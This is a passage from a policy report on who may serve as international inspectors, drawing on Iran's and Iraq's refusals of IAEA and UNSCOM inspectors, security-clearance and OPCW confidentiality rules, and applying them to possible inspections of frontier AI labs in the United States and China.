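The refusals seem to have done little immediate damage. The Iranian diplomat said the IAEA had proposed more than 200 inspectors, so the 38 Iran refused were fewer than one in five. The IAEA (2007) said it still had enough inspectors to do its work. It also said the details of designations were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the 38 included many people with the same rare skill.

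In June 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, accusing them of giving false information about its nuclear work. The IAEA defended the inspectors, and that September it reported that Iran's repeated objections to experienced inspectors were hampering inspections. Inspectors who know a country's nuclear plants well are harder to replace, so refusing two of them could cause more concern than the earlier refusal of 38.

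### Iran removes the enrichment experts

In September 2023, Iran refused inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb if operators run the process further. An inspector who has visited an enrichment plant for years may notice a new pipe between two groups of centrifuges that a newcomer would miss.

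On 16 September, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designations of several experienced inspectors. It had recently withdrawn another inspector's designation. The IAEA (2023) said these inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency did not give their exact number or nationalities.

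Iran's foreign ministry said the decision was retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). This suggests that the inspectors' nationality mattered, although it does not prove that they all came from those four countries. By its own account, Iran excluded inspectors to retaliate against governments they did not work for.

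Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the move "disproportionate and unprecedented". The IAEA accepted that its agreement with Iran formally permitted the withdrawals, but objected to how Iran had used its right. The four governments said Iran's actions would undermine the agency's ability to work effectively (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, 2023). In November Grossi told reporters that losing these inspectors was a "very serious blow", VOA reported.

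In June 2024, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of inspectors' designations. The Board could press Iran to restore them but could not do so itself. The IAEA had to keep working with the inspectors it had left, or accept even less information about Iran's enrichment plants.

### Iran closes the sites

By late 2026, Iran was keeping the IAEA out of its most important nuclear sites altogether. Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025, and another war began on 28 February 2026. According to the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA has had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 since those attacks, and its only inspections in the quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

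The IAEA no longer knows what has happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and that inspectors had long been ready to return. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

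Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that the attacks had disrupted the inspections and that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

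Iran has some reason to worry that inspections could help an attacker. An inspector returning to a bombed site could learn which rooms survived and where workers had moved equipment. Even an honest inspector's report might help an attacker if it leaked. But the same information would help the IAEA find out whether Iran still has material for a bomb. If Iran kept inspectors away for as long as anyone might attack it, the agency could be unable to check the material for years.

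Replacing individual inspectors would not solve this problem, because Iran is refusing access to places, and inspectors of any nationality would learn as much about the damage. In a report on 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards restoring access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### Iraq expels the Americans

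Iraq explicitly objected to inspectors because of their nationality. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. By October 1997, the commission had concluded that Iraq was still hiding important information. On 23 October, the Council threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling abroad, but China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained.

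Six days later Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, announced that no American could take part in the commission's work in Iraq and that the Americans had a week to leave. Many observers thought Iraq was trying to widen the split in the Council, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997).

Aziz argued that an international commission could work without Americans and that no single nationality should dominate it, Inter Press Service reported. He claimed Americans made up almost a third of its pool of about 180 people. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led the commission, put their share at 14%, below Chile's 22%. Six of the roughly 40 inspectors then in Iraq were American.

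But American influence did not depend only on the number of Americans. Six people with access to sensitive sites and advanced equipment could have more influence than a larger group of support staff. Aziz also said that the American government was hostile to Iraq. That argument was stronger, because the United States was considering military action against the country.

Butler refused to let Iraq choose his staff. If the commission gave in over Americans, he asked, "who's next?" He suspended operations, then tried to resume them on 3 November with the Americans still on the teams. Iraq turned teams away from sites on five consecutive days because they included Americans. According to the United Nations (1997), Iraq also moved equipment that the commission was monitoring, and the commission's cameras appeared to have been covered or tampered with.

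Iraq said it had moved the equipment to protect it from an American attack. That may have been true, but the commission needed to watch the equipment because Iraq could use it to make weapons. Butler could not tell from the equipment's absence whether Iraq was protecting it or hiding evidence.

On 12 November the Security Council, including the five members that had abstained in October, voted unanimously to impose the travel ban. The Council condemned Iraq for excluding inspectors "on the grounds of their nationality" and demanded that it cooperate without conditions. The ban applied to officials responsible for obstructing the commission and was to end one day after Butler reported that Iraq was giving his teams unrestricted access.

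Iraq expelled the six Americans the next day. Aziz offered to accept replacements from other countries, but Butler withdrew nearly all his staff instead. He said that staying without the Americans would have "completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him". The Council again condemned the expulsion, this time in a statement read by its Chinese president, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Expulsion of Special Commission Members* (1997).

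Russia then negotiated a settlement. On 20 November, Iraq agreed to accept the commission's full staff, and the inspectors returned the next day. They resumed work on 22 November, according to *UNSCOM*, a United Nations chronology of the commission's work.

The agreement restored the Americans but did not end the dispute. In January 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with one team, saying that it had too many American and British members. The Council called this unacceptable the next day. By then Iraq was also refusing access to presidential sites, a problem that changing the inspectors' nationalities would not have solved. The commission and the IAEA withdrew their staff in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and inspectors did not return until 2002.

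### Was Iraq right about spying?

Iraq had a better case than the Council's response suggested. In November 1997 it accused the United States of spying on Iraq and its leaders with a U-2 surveillance plane that flew for the commission. In early 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq.

According to the most damaging account, American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from the commission's cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad, and hid antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications. The commission's leaders said they had not known about this. The commission had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes.

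The commission had reason to listen in because Iraq was deceiving it. But a conversation about moving missile parts might also reveal where guards were stationed or how Iraq protected its president. American intelligence could use that information for purposes the Security Council never approved. Iraq could therefore be hiding weapons and still be right that someone was using the inspections to spy on it.

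The commission's staffing made this easier, because many inspectors were on loan from governments, which continued to pay them. An inspector who expects to return to a government job may find it hard to refuse that government's requests. The commission also depended on the same governments for intelligence and equipment.

### Would vetting have prevented it?

A right to refuse individual inspectors would probably not have stopped the eavesdropping. Iraq would have needed to know which technicians worked for American intelligence, and their CVs were unlikely to show this. If Iraq had refused one, the United States could have proposed another whose record raised less suspicion.

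Excluding all Americans from the beginning might have worked better, since it could have kept out the people who installed the antennas, or at least forced American intelligence to find someone else. But a British technician might have agreed to help, and a Chilean could have installed a sealed box without knowing what was inside. The U-2 took its pictures from the air, and information could pass to governments through the commission's headquarters in New York.

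The antennas were already in place by November 1997. Expelling six Americans would not have removed them, although it might have made the system harder to maintain.

Checking the equipment would have addressed the problem more directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host examine an inspection team's equipment when the team arrives. Iraqi engineers might have found the antennas if they could have opened every device. But they might also have learned how to defeat the cameras, so it would have been safer to have a neutral laboratory do the check. Even experts can miss a well-hidden component.

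Another remedy was to change the inspectors' employer. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were United Nations employees. This gave inspectors a clearer duty to the UN but could not guarantee that none would secretly help a government.

In October 2002 the United States and Britain proposed a draft resolution, reproduced by the University of Cambridge, that would have let any permanent member of the Security Council ask for a representative on any inspection team. Americans could have joined every visit, whether or not UNMOVIC needed their skills. After the revelations of 1999, this would have made it much easier for Iraq to dismiss the inspectors as spies.

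The Council adopted a different text, Resolution 1441, on 8 November 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. UNMOVIC and the IAEA were to choose their own teams from the "most qualified and experienced experts available", as quoted in the University of Texas' *The Politics of Oil*. The resolution did not guarantee the Council's powerful states a place on the teams, and Iraq still had no right to refuse anyone.

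### Which rules made a difference?

Iraq faced a much stronger response than Iran for rejecting a similar share of inspectors. Iraq excluded six of about 40 inspectors in the country, or 15%, and received a unanimous condemnation and a travel ban. Iran refused up to 19% of the inspectors proposed in 2007 and received a letter asking it to reconsider. Iran could say that it was using an ordinary right, whereas Iraq was defying a binding Security Council decision. The law was not the only difference, since Iraq was already under sanctions and suspected of hiding weapons.

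A requirement to give a good reason might have protected the inspectors whom Iran removed in 2023. Retaliation against four Western governments would not have counted as a good reason under New START. Iran might have accused the inspectors of breaking the rules instead, but the IAEA could then have asked for evidence. The requirement would also make it harder for honest governments to refuse inspectors when their suspicions rest on secret intelligence.

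Strict rules on individual inspectors, like New START's, are useful only while a government still wants inspections to continue. The United States found Russia in violation of the treaty from 2022 for refusing all inspections, according to NTI. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The IAEA's rule on "repeated refusal" has a different weakness. A state can remove several specialists in one decision, as Iran did in 2023, and argue about whether that counts as repeated. The OPCW's test suits this case better because it depends on whether refusals are hampering the work.

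An inspectorate can also respond by refusing to work without the people the state has refused. Butler did this in Iraq, and the OPCW did something similar when Syria refused an expert a visa. Butler's withdrawal pressured Iraq because the Security Council was united and Iraq feared an attack. If the IAEA had left Iran in 2023, it would have given up the monitoring it still had at the enrichment plants, without any assurance that the Council would act.

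## Can an international inspector hold a security clearance?

An inspector can hold a security clearance from their own government, but other governments have little reason to rely on it. The United States reserves ordinary clearances for its citizens, and its narrow exception for foreigners does not seem to fit someone who works for an international organisation. The OPCW manages without national clearances by restricting what its staff may see and record, making them sign secrecy agreements and letting each State Party refuse inspectors it does not trust.

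### What a clearance tests

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see its classified information. The basic American rules are in *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which President Clinton signed that August. Investigators look into the person's background, then trained officials judge whether the person is loyal to the United States, honest, discreet and free from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". The officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

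Finances matter because a person in debt is easier to bribe, and a person who suddenly becomes rich may already have taken a bribe. Anyone with a clearance must agree to let investigators obtain their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel while they hold it and for three years afterwards. People who see the most sensitive secrets, such as the identities of undercover agents, must also report their own finances and those of their spouse and dependent children.

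A person with a clearance must still sign a non-disclosure agreement and may see only what their work requires. For example, a cleared naval engineer has no right to read files about nerve agents.

These checks help a government decide whom to trust with its own secrets. An American clearance is evidence that someone is loyal to the United States, so it would do little to reassure Iran. American agencies generally have to accept one another's decisions about a person, but the order does not require them to accept a foreign government's decisions.

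The government also decides who gets a clearance and how long they keep it. In January 2025 President Trump granted interim top-level clearances to some of his appointees because of a backlog, according to ClearanceJobs' *Trump Signs Two Security Clearance Related Executive Orders* (2025). He later revoked the clearances of Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and lawyers involved in legal actions against him, ClearanceJobs reported. An inspector whose job required a clearance would depend on the government that granted it.

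### Can a foreigner see American secrets?

Under the 1995 order, an agency with compelling reasons can give a foreign employee "limited access" for a particular programme or contract. The employee must have special expertise, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. The employee cannot see anything more secret than the United States is willing to release to their country of citizenship, unless senior officials make an exception.

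Nationality therefore matters even if the individual has a perfect record. The United States shares many secrets with Britain, so a British chemist might be allowed to see a good deal, while a Chinese chemist with the same skills and record could see almost nothing.

The current rules for companies with classified contracts, published in the eCFR (the government's online collection of regulations), are stricter. A foreigner can get limited access only if they have a rare skill that is urgently needed for a specific government contract and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they cannot see top secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or secrets supplied by other governments.

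An OPCW inspector probably would not qualify for a clearance. The 1995 order covers people who work for or on behalf of an American agency. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) allows limited access only to foreigners "not representing a foreign government or other entity", and the OPCW seems to be such an entity.

An American on the OPCW's staff could more easily hold a clearance, and the Senate expected that some would. Condition 5 of the U.S. Senate's (1997) resolution approving the Convention requires the President to report to Congress on intelligence given to the OPCW, except intelligence meant only for "appropriately cleared United States Government personnel serving with the Organization".

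The American might then know from secret intelligence why a factory was suspicious but be unable to tell their foreign colleagues. The Convention would also forbid them to tell Washington what they learned there.

### China's law on state secrets

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also has three levels of secrecy. It covers economic and scientific matters as well as military ones, so a technical process at a factory could be a state secret. Employers must vet people before giving them posts that involve secrets, and the law requires good political character as well as competence. People in these posts need permission to travel abroad and face restrictions for a period after they leave the post.

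The law leaves access by foreign employees to separate government rules. It is unclear whether or how an inspector employed by an international organisation would qualify. An inspector cleared by China would also have trouble persuading the United States of their independence, and one cleared by the United States would have the same trouble with Iran.

### How the OPCW protects secrets

The OPCW also uses the word "clearance", but to mean permission to see particular information for a particular job. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires a written description of the confidential information each post needs. It does not require a background investigation of the kind the United States carries out.

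In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts sensitive information into three levels.

| Level | What a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm a state, a company or the Convention | General reports on inspections |
| Protected | Cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly protected | Cause serious damage | Samples, site plans, process diagrams, lists of customers |

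The state that supplies information to the OPCW chooses its confidentiality level. The OPCW keeps a register of staff who regularly see confidential information about each state, and it records who opens each file. Where possible, it stores information about factories under codes so that a reader cannot immediately identify the site. Staff normally need another senior official's consent to copy highly protected material.

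Employees also sign secrecy agreements, for which the OPCW (2015) has a standard text. These cover their time at the organisation and the following five years. The Annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, and this ban has no time limit. They may not share the information with their own government either.

### Refusal as a substitute for a clearance

The OPCW must notify a State Party at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. For inspectors, notice of a proposed designation meets this requirement under paragraph 11 of the Annex. A government reviewing the list of proposed inspectors is therefore deciding both which inspectors to admit and which may see its confidential information.

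The right to refuse inspectors serves as the host's substitute for a clearance, but it is a much cruder check. The host must judge an inspector from a short CV and whatever its intelligence services know. It cannot require the inspector to attend an interview or hand over bank records. Officials must also actively decide to grant a clearance, whereas a host can accept an inspector by doing nothing.

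A refused inspector also has fewer rights than an American who is denied a clearance. The American can normally get a written explanation, hire a lawyer and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The Convention gives the inspector no right to an explanation or an appeal.

The substitute also does not cover staff who work only at headquarters. The OPCW must tell a state that an analyst in The Hague will see its confidential files, but the Annex does not give the state a right to refuse the analyst. The state can complain to the Director-General, who has the final say over who needs which information. An analyst who reads a hundred inspection reports may learn more than an inspector who visits one factory. Jesse Helms raised a similar worry in 1995.

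### What happens after a leak?

If a State Party alleges that someone has leaked its information, the Director-General must investigate. The Director-General can suspend an employee during a serious case and discipline anyone found responsible. Former employees can lose financial entitlements or be barred from working for the OPCW again.

In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. Under the OPCW's policy, a waiver requires proof that the person was responsible for the leak and that it caused damage.

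Even then, a government has to be willing to prosecute. If an inspector gave a secret to their own government and then went home, that government would have little reason to put them on trial. The company that lost the secret could not recover its losses from the OPCW, because the Annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. The journal article *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* describes the OPCW's rules in this area as different from those of other international organisations.

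A commission of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, can consider disputes between a state and the organisation. It first tries to mediate. If that fails, it can recommend a solution, but it cannot impose one on the OPCW.

The Senate wanted a stronger guarantee for American companies. Under Condition 16, the President must act on persuasive information that an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's confidential information and caused it a financial loss. The process has three steps:

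1. The President notifies Congress within 30 days of the government receiving the information.
2. Within another 270 days, the President certifies that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity.
3. If the President cannot do so, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the immunity is waived or the company is satisfied with another solution.

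This gives the Director-General a strong financial reason to waive immunity, even if the evidence is weaker than the OPCW's own policy requires. But Condition 16 does not cover accidental leaks or military secrets. The threat may also be less effective now than in 1997, because the United States is already behind on its payments for other reasons.

### Who should vet the inspectors?

An inspectorate could rely on clearances from its inspectors' home governments, vet the inspectors itself, or let each host vet them. These approaches can be combined, but each makes the inspector depend on a different party.

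| Who vets | Whom the inspector depends on | Who might distrust the result |
|---|---|---|
| The home government | The government that can withdraw the clearance | Hosts that are its rivals |
| The inspectorate | The head of the organisation | Hosts that think their rivals control it |
| The host | The government under inspection | Other states that want a thorough inspection |

#### The home government

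NATO relies on its members to vouch for their own citizens. Under American rules for companies, for example, a German can see NATO information while working on a specific NATO contract if the German government provides a NATO clearance certificate.

Governments can help each other with the checks. If a German applicant once lived in Chicago, for example, the 1995 order lets American agencies investigate that period at the German government's request, provided the applicant consents.

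This works because NATO members have already agreed to share certain secrets. Between rivals, the same certificate could reduce trust. If China vouched for a Chinese inspector, American officials might mainly conclude that the inspector was close to the Chinese government. The inspector would also have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed China, because China could withdraw the clearance.

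The chemical weapons rules treat observers at challenge inspections similarly. The state that sends an observer is responsible for their conduct and must be able to punish them for leaks as it would one of its own officials. But an observer openly represents a government, whereas an inspector is supposed to be independent of all governments.

#### The inspectorate

If the inspectorate did the vetting, it could apply the same standard to everyone, and no single government could end an inspector's career by withdrawing a clearance. But it would have no police or intelligence files of its own, so it would have to ask governments for information, and a government could conceal a spy's past or invent accusations against a critic. The 1995 order authorises American agencies to run checks for foreign governments, but does not mention international organisations.

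Some hosts would distrust the result anyway. Iraq, for example, would hardly have accepted UNSCOM's word.

#### The host

The host has the strongest reason to vet inspectors carefully, since it would suffer most from a leak. But an inspector who depends on the host's approval may hesitate to ask difficult questions, and other states may suspect that the host has kept out the most capable people. The Convention reduces these risks by letting hosts refuse inspectors but not choose them.

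A full clearance from the host state would create a worse problem. If the United States required OPCW inspectors to get a US clearance on its usual terms, they would have to give the US government access to their bank records and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An inspector who then found evidence of a violation in a classified file might break that agreement by reporting it to the OPCW.

### What vetting misses

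Vetting does not reliably catch spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, kept his clearance while he sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The 1995 order lets investigators examine an employee's finances if they find unexplained wealth, which might have exposed Ames earlier, since he had bought a house with cash. But financial checks would not catch someone who spied out of conviction or hid the money better.

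Vetting also excludes honest people. Suppose 100 people apply to be inspectors and two of them would pass secrets to a government. If the checks catch one of the two and wrongly reject 10% of the honest applicants, the inspectorate loses about ten honest people to stop one spy, and one of the remaining 89 or so inspectors is still a spy. The chance that a randomly chosen team of four includes a spy falls from about 8% to 4.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a host might still want to cover its equipment after careful vetting.

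The honest people who fail vetting may be unusually independent. A chemist who has lived in four countries and married a foreigner may have no strong ties to any government, but investigators will find their past harder to check and may worry about conflicting loyalties.

Dissidents would have particular trouble getting a clearance from their home government. Russia arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 after he publicly revealed that it was developing new nerve agents. Few people knew more about what an inspector in Russia should look for, but Russia would presumably never have cleared him. A host state could also object, with some reason, that he had already disclosed one government's secrets.

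### Limiting what inspectors can learn

A host can protect itself without knowing which inspector is a spy if it limits what all of them can learn. American companies can hide equipment and papers, and can limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area and how long they stay, as Lugar noted in the Congressional Record.

The OPCW's own rules go further and forbid inspectors to record confidential information unrelated to the inspection, even if they come across it by accident. The host can keep site plans and photographs locked up at the factory between visits. It can ask inspectors to leave personal belongings outside or change their clothes, since dust on them might reveal what a plant makes. If an instrument has picked up secret information, the host can keep the part that contains it or, as a last resort, the whole instrument.

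Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, hosts can also object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists that a question is relevant, the team submits it to the host in writing. The host can still refuse to answer to protect a secret, but the team can record the refusal in its report.

The United States applies a similar principle to its own employees. Under the 1995 order, an agency may not give people clearances just to let them move around a restricted area if it can reasonably keep classified information away from them. An inspector without a clearance can likewise visit a military laboratory if the staff put away the secret files first.

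These precautions do not require a government to insult another country by rejecting its citizens. They also protect against honest mistakes, such as an inspector leaving a notebook on a train.

But a cover protecting a valuable catalyst can also hide a banned chemical. The OPCW's policy forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal violations, and after consultations, states cannot keep relevant information out of the inspection team's preliminary findings. Inspectors may still struggle to show that something is relevant if they have not seen it.

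Limits on access are easiest to accept when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. To learn whether a tank contains a nerve agent, they might need only an instrument that reports whether listed chemicals are present and nothing else about the contents. But the experts trying to reconstruct Syria's chemical weapons programme needed to compare documents, question officials and notice what was missing. A host cannot hide much from that kind of inspection without defeating its purpose, so the host has more reason to care who the inspectors are.

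## Who could inspect AI labs in the United States, China and elsewhere?

If governments created an international body to inspect AI labs, the United States and China would probably each refuse inspectors from the other. Most inspectors acceptable to both would come from other countries, and few would have worked at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. This forecast is based on today's export rules, travel limits and disputes, and on how governments have treated arms inspectors.

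### What do the proposals say about choosing inspectors?

Most published proposals for AI agreements would send inspectors to data centres to check on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so it does not consider which inspectors a host might refuse.

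The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, has published an unusually specific draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervise those using between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft treats inspectors differently depending on their job.

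| Job | Who does it | What say the host has |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a supervised training run | Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the site | The draft gives it none |
| Auditing high-risk organisations from the inside | Auditors provided by the United States and China | The draft gives it none |
| Searching a suspected site | People from standing lists | It must approve the team, and so must the state that asked for the search |

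At sensitive data centres, foreign inspectors might get less physical access, and the coalition would rely more on automatic checks.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only the host can refuse an inspector, but in this draft the accuser can veto the team too. An Executive Council must also approve the search. At first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own labs before anyone discussed the team.

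The draft does not specify whether a state must give a reason for rejecting someone, how many people it may reject or what happens if it does not reply. It also does not specify whether a state can withdraw its approval once the Council has ordered a search. That could matter a great deal, because the host has only 24 hours to let the team in. The articles on inspectors do not mention security clearances or bar any nationality from a search team.

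Other proposals are less specific about who the inspectors would be. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 possible ways to check a ban on some AI research, including full-time auditors inside companies, but treats the make-up of the inspecting body as a political question for others to settle. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. They do not discuss inspectors' nationality, states' right to refuse inspectors or security clearance, and they list professional staffing among the work still to do.

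*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares inspectors sent by the other side with inspectors from a third party. A host may be less likely to suspect a third party of coming to steal secrets, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, the paper suggests that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The United States, for example, might send Brazilians to question Chinese researchers, though China might still object that the Brazilians worked for the US government.

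Past treaties suggest that the number of member states will affect who inspects AI labs. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms agreements between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two parties, 58 of 61 arrangements (95%) used the parties' own inspectors. In larger treaties, 53% did, and the rest used an international body.

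An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably look like the START nuclear treaties, an option that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also mentions for counting chips. Neither side could sensibly refuse all of the other's citizens, because the agreement's purpose would be to let them in, but they could still argue about individual inspectors. Refusals by nationality become a serious problem when many countries share one inspectorate and each expects it to be neutral.

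### What could an inspector learn?

A host has more reason to care about an inspector's nationality if the job exposes valuable secrets. Counting chips reveals much less than reviewing the code that trains a model.

| Task | What the inspector needs to see | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Server racks, serial numbers and inventory records | The size and layout of the data centre |
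| Checking monitoring devices for tampering | A random sample of chips or racks | Some knowledge of the site's hardware security |
| Reviewing a training run | Code, data and training records | Ways to train better models more cheaply |
| Testing a model | The model's answers, and perhaps the model itself | Knowledge of what the model can do |

Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that international inspectors could start counting chips immediately. But even this job needs some expertise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that a company can stage what inspectors see, citing the indictment that year of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom American prosecutors accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

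A visit to an AI developer could include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and perhaps a review of code, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

The most obvious secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. An inspector could not memorise the weights but might copy them onto a hidden device. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors at supervised training runs from taking away storage devices or data.

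Training methods are harder to protect because an expert can remember a good idea after the inspection. Scher notes that these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to read the training code to confirm that it used only approved techniques. The coalition's technical staff would also have to pass everything they received to both the United States and China. The United States could keep a particular Chinese expert out of a search, but the draft's reporting rules could still give China much of what the search team learned.

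An inspector might also discover an ability that a company has not announced. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

A Chinese inspector who had been testing one of those models might have known before the Chinese government did. An inspector loyal to the inspectorate would have had to keep quiet while Chinese networks remained exposed. Telling Beijing could have helped it protect those networks or attack others. The United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record, so a British inspector would have faced less of a conflict.

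### Whom would the United States refuse?

American export law already treats people differently by nationality. The Export Administration Regulations treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a company would need a licence to send the technology to China, it also needs one to explain it to a Chinese visitor in California. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

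These rules cover much of the technology behind advanced chips, but not everything an AI inspector might see. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A treaty would presumably need to exempt inspectors from such rules, and Congress might be reluctant to exempt Chinese citizens.

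American labs have their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would stop serving companies with majority owners in China or other places where it does not offer its models. A lab with such a policy is unlikely to welcome a Chinese inspector. Under rules like the OPCW's, however, the government would decide whether to refuse an inspector, and the lab could only ask it to do so.

The government and the labs may disagree about whom to trust. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation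 unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

This case was about a supplier, so it is only indirect evidence about inspectors. But if the Pentagon worries about an American company's influence over its own model, it would probably worry about foreigners having access to a model that the military uses. It might even object to an American inspector who had worked for Anthropic.

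A state could also refuse inspectors over a political dispute, even if the inspectors themselves pose no new risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States revoked the visas of Russia's nuclear inspectors in June 2023, after Russia suspended New START.

The United States would most likely refuse nearly all inspectors from China, and probably all those from Russia and Iran. It might instead avoid the problem by setting up an inspectorate with its allies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an agency without China is more likely than one with it, partly because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency would have fewer disputes over inspectors, but it could not inspect Chinese labs.

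### Whom would China refuse?

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. For the same reason, China would probably not want Americans to question them in China.

China could cite its secrecy law as a legal reason to refuse inspectors. It might also refuse inspectors from countries that help the United States restrict China's access to advanced chips, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Iran did something similar in 2023, when it excluded inspectors to punish their home countries.

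The travel limits could also affect which Chinese inspectors are available. If China did not let its best engineers move to an international headquarters, the inspectorate would get Chinese staff with less experience of frontier labs. American labs might then face weaker inspections even if the United States accepted every Chinese candidate.

Both governments could refuse people who have moved between the two countries. A Chinese-born engineer who became Canadian and worked in California may be well qualified, but American officials might fear that China could threaten the engineer's parents, and Chinese officials might suspect that American intelligence had recruited the engineer. If states could refuse inspectors without giving reasons, neither government would need evidence for its concern.

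### Inspectors from other countries

The United States might accept British experts more readily than other foreigners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the only non-American government organisation to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's newsletter post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The institute has also recruited technical staff from American AI developers. These ties make it useful to American labs, but could make its staff unacceptable to China.

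The European Union has the legal power to evaluate AI models without relying on a company's goodwill. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it, including its source code. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, but the article does not give a company or its home government the right to reject an expert because of nationality.

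But the Commission's power as a regulator comes from access to the European market. It can fine an American company that does business in Europe, but it cannot send a team into a lab in California without permission. An AI inspectorate would need physical access to places outside its members' territory or market, so it would have to bargain with the government that controls that access.

Countries outside the two blocs would also object to some inspectors. India might not want Chinese or Pakistani inspectors in its data centres, and a Gulf state might not want Iranians. An expert from a country that is neutral between the United States and China could therefore still be unacceptable elsewhere.

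### Foreigners already work at the labs

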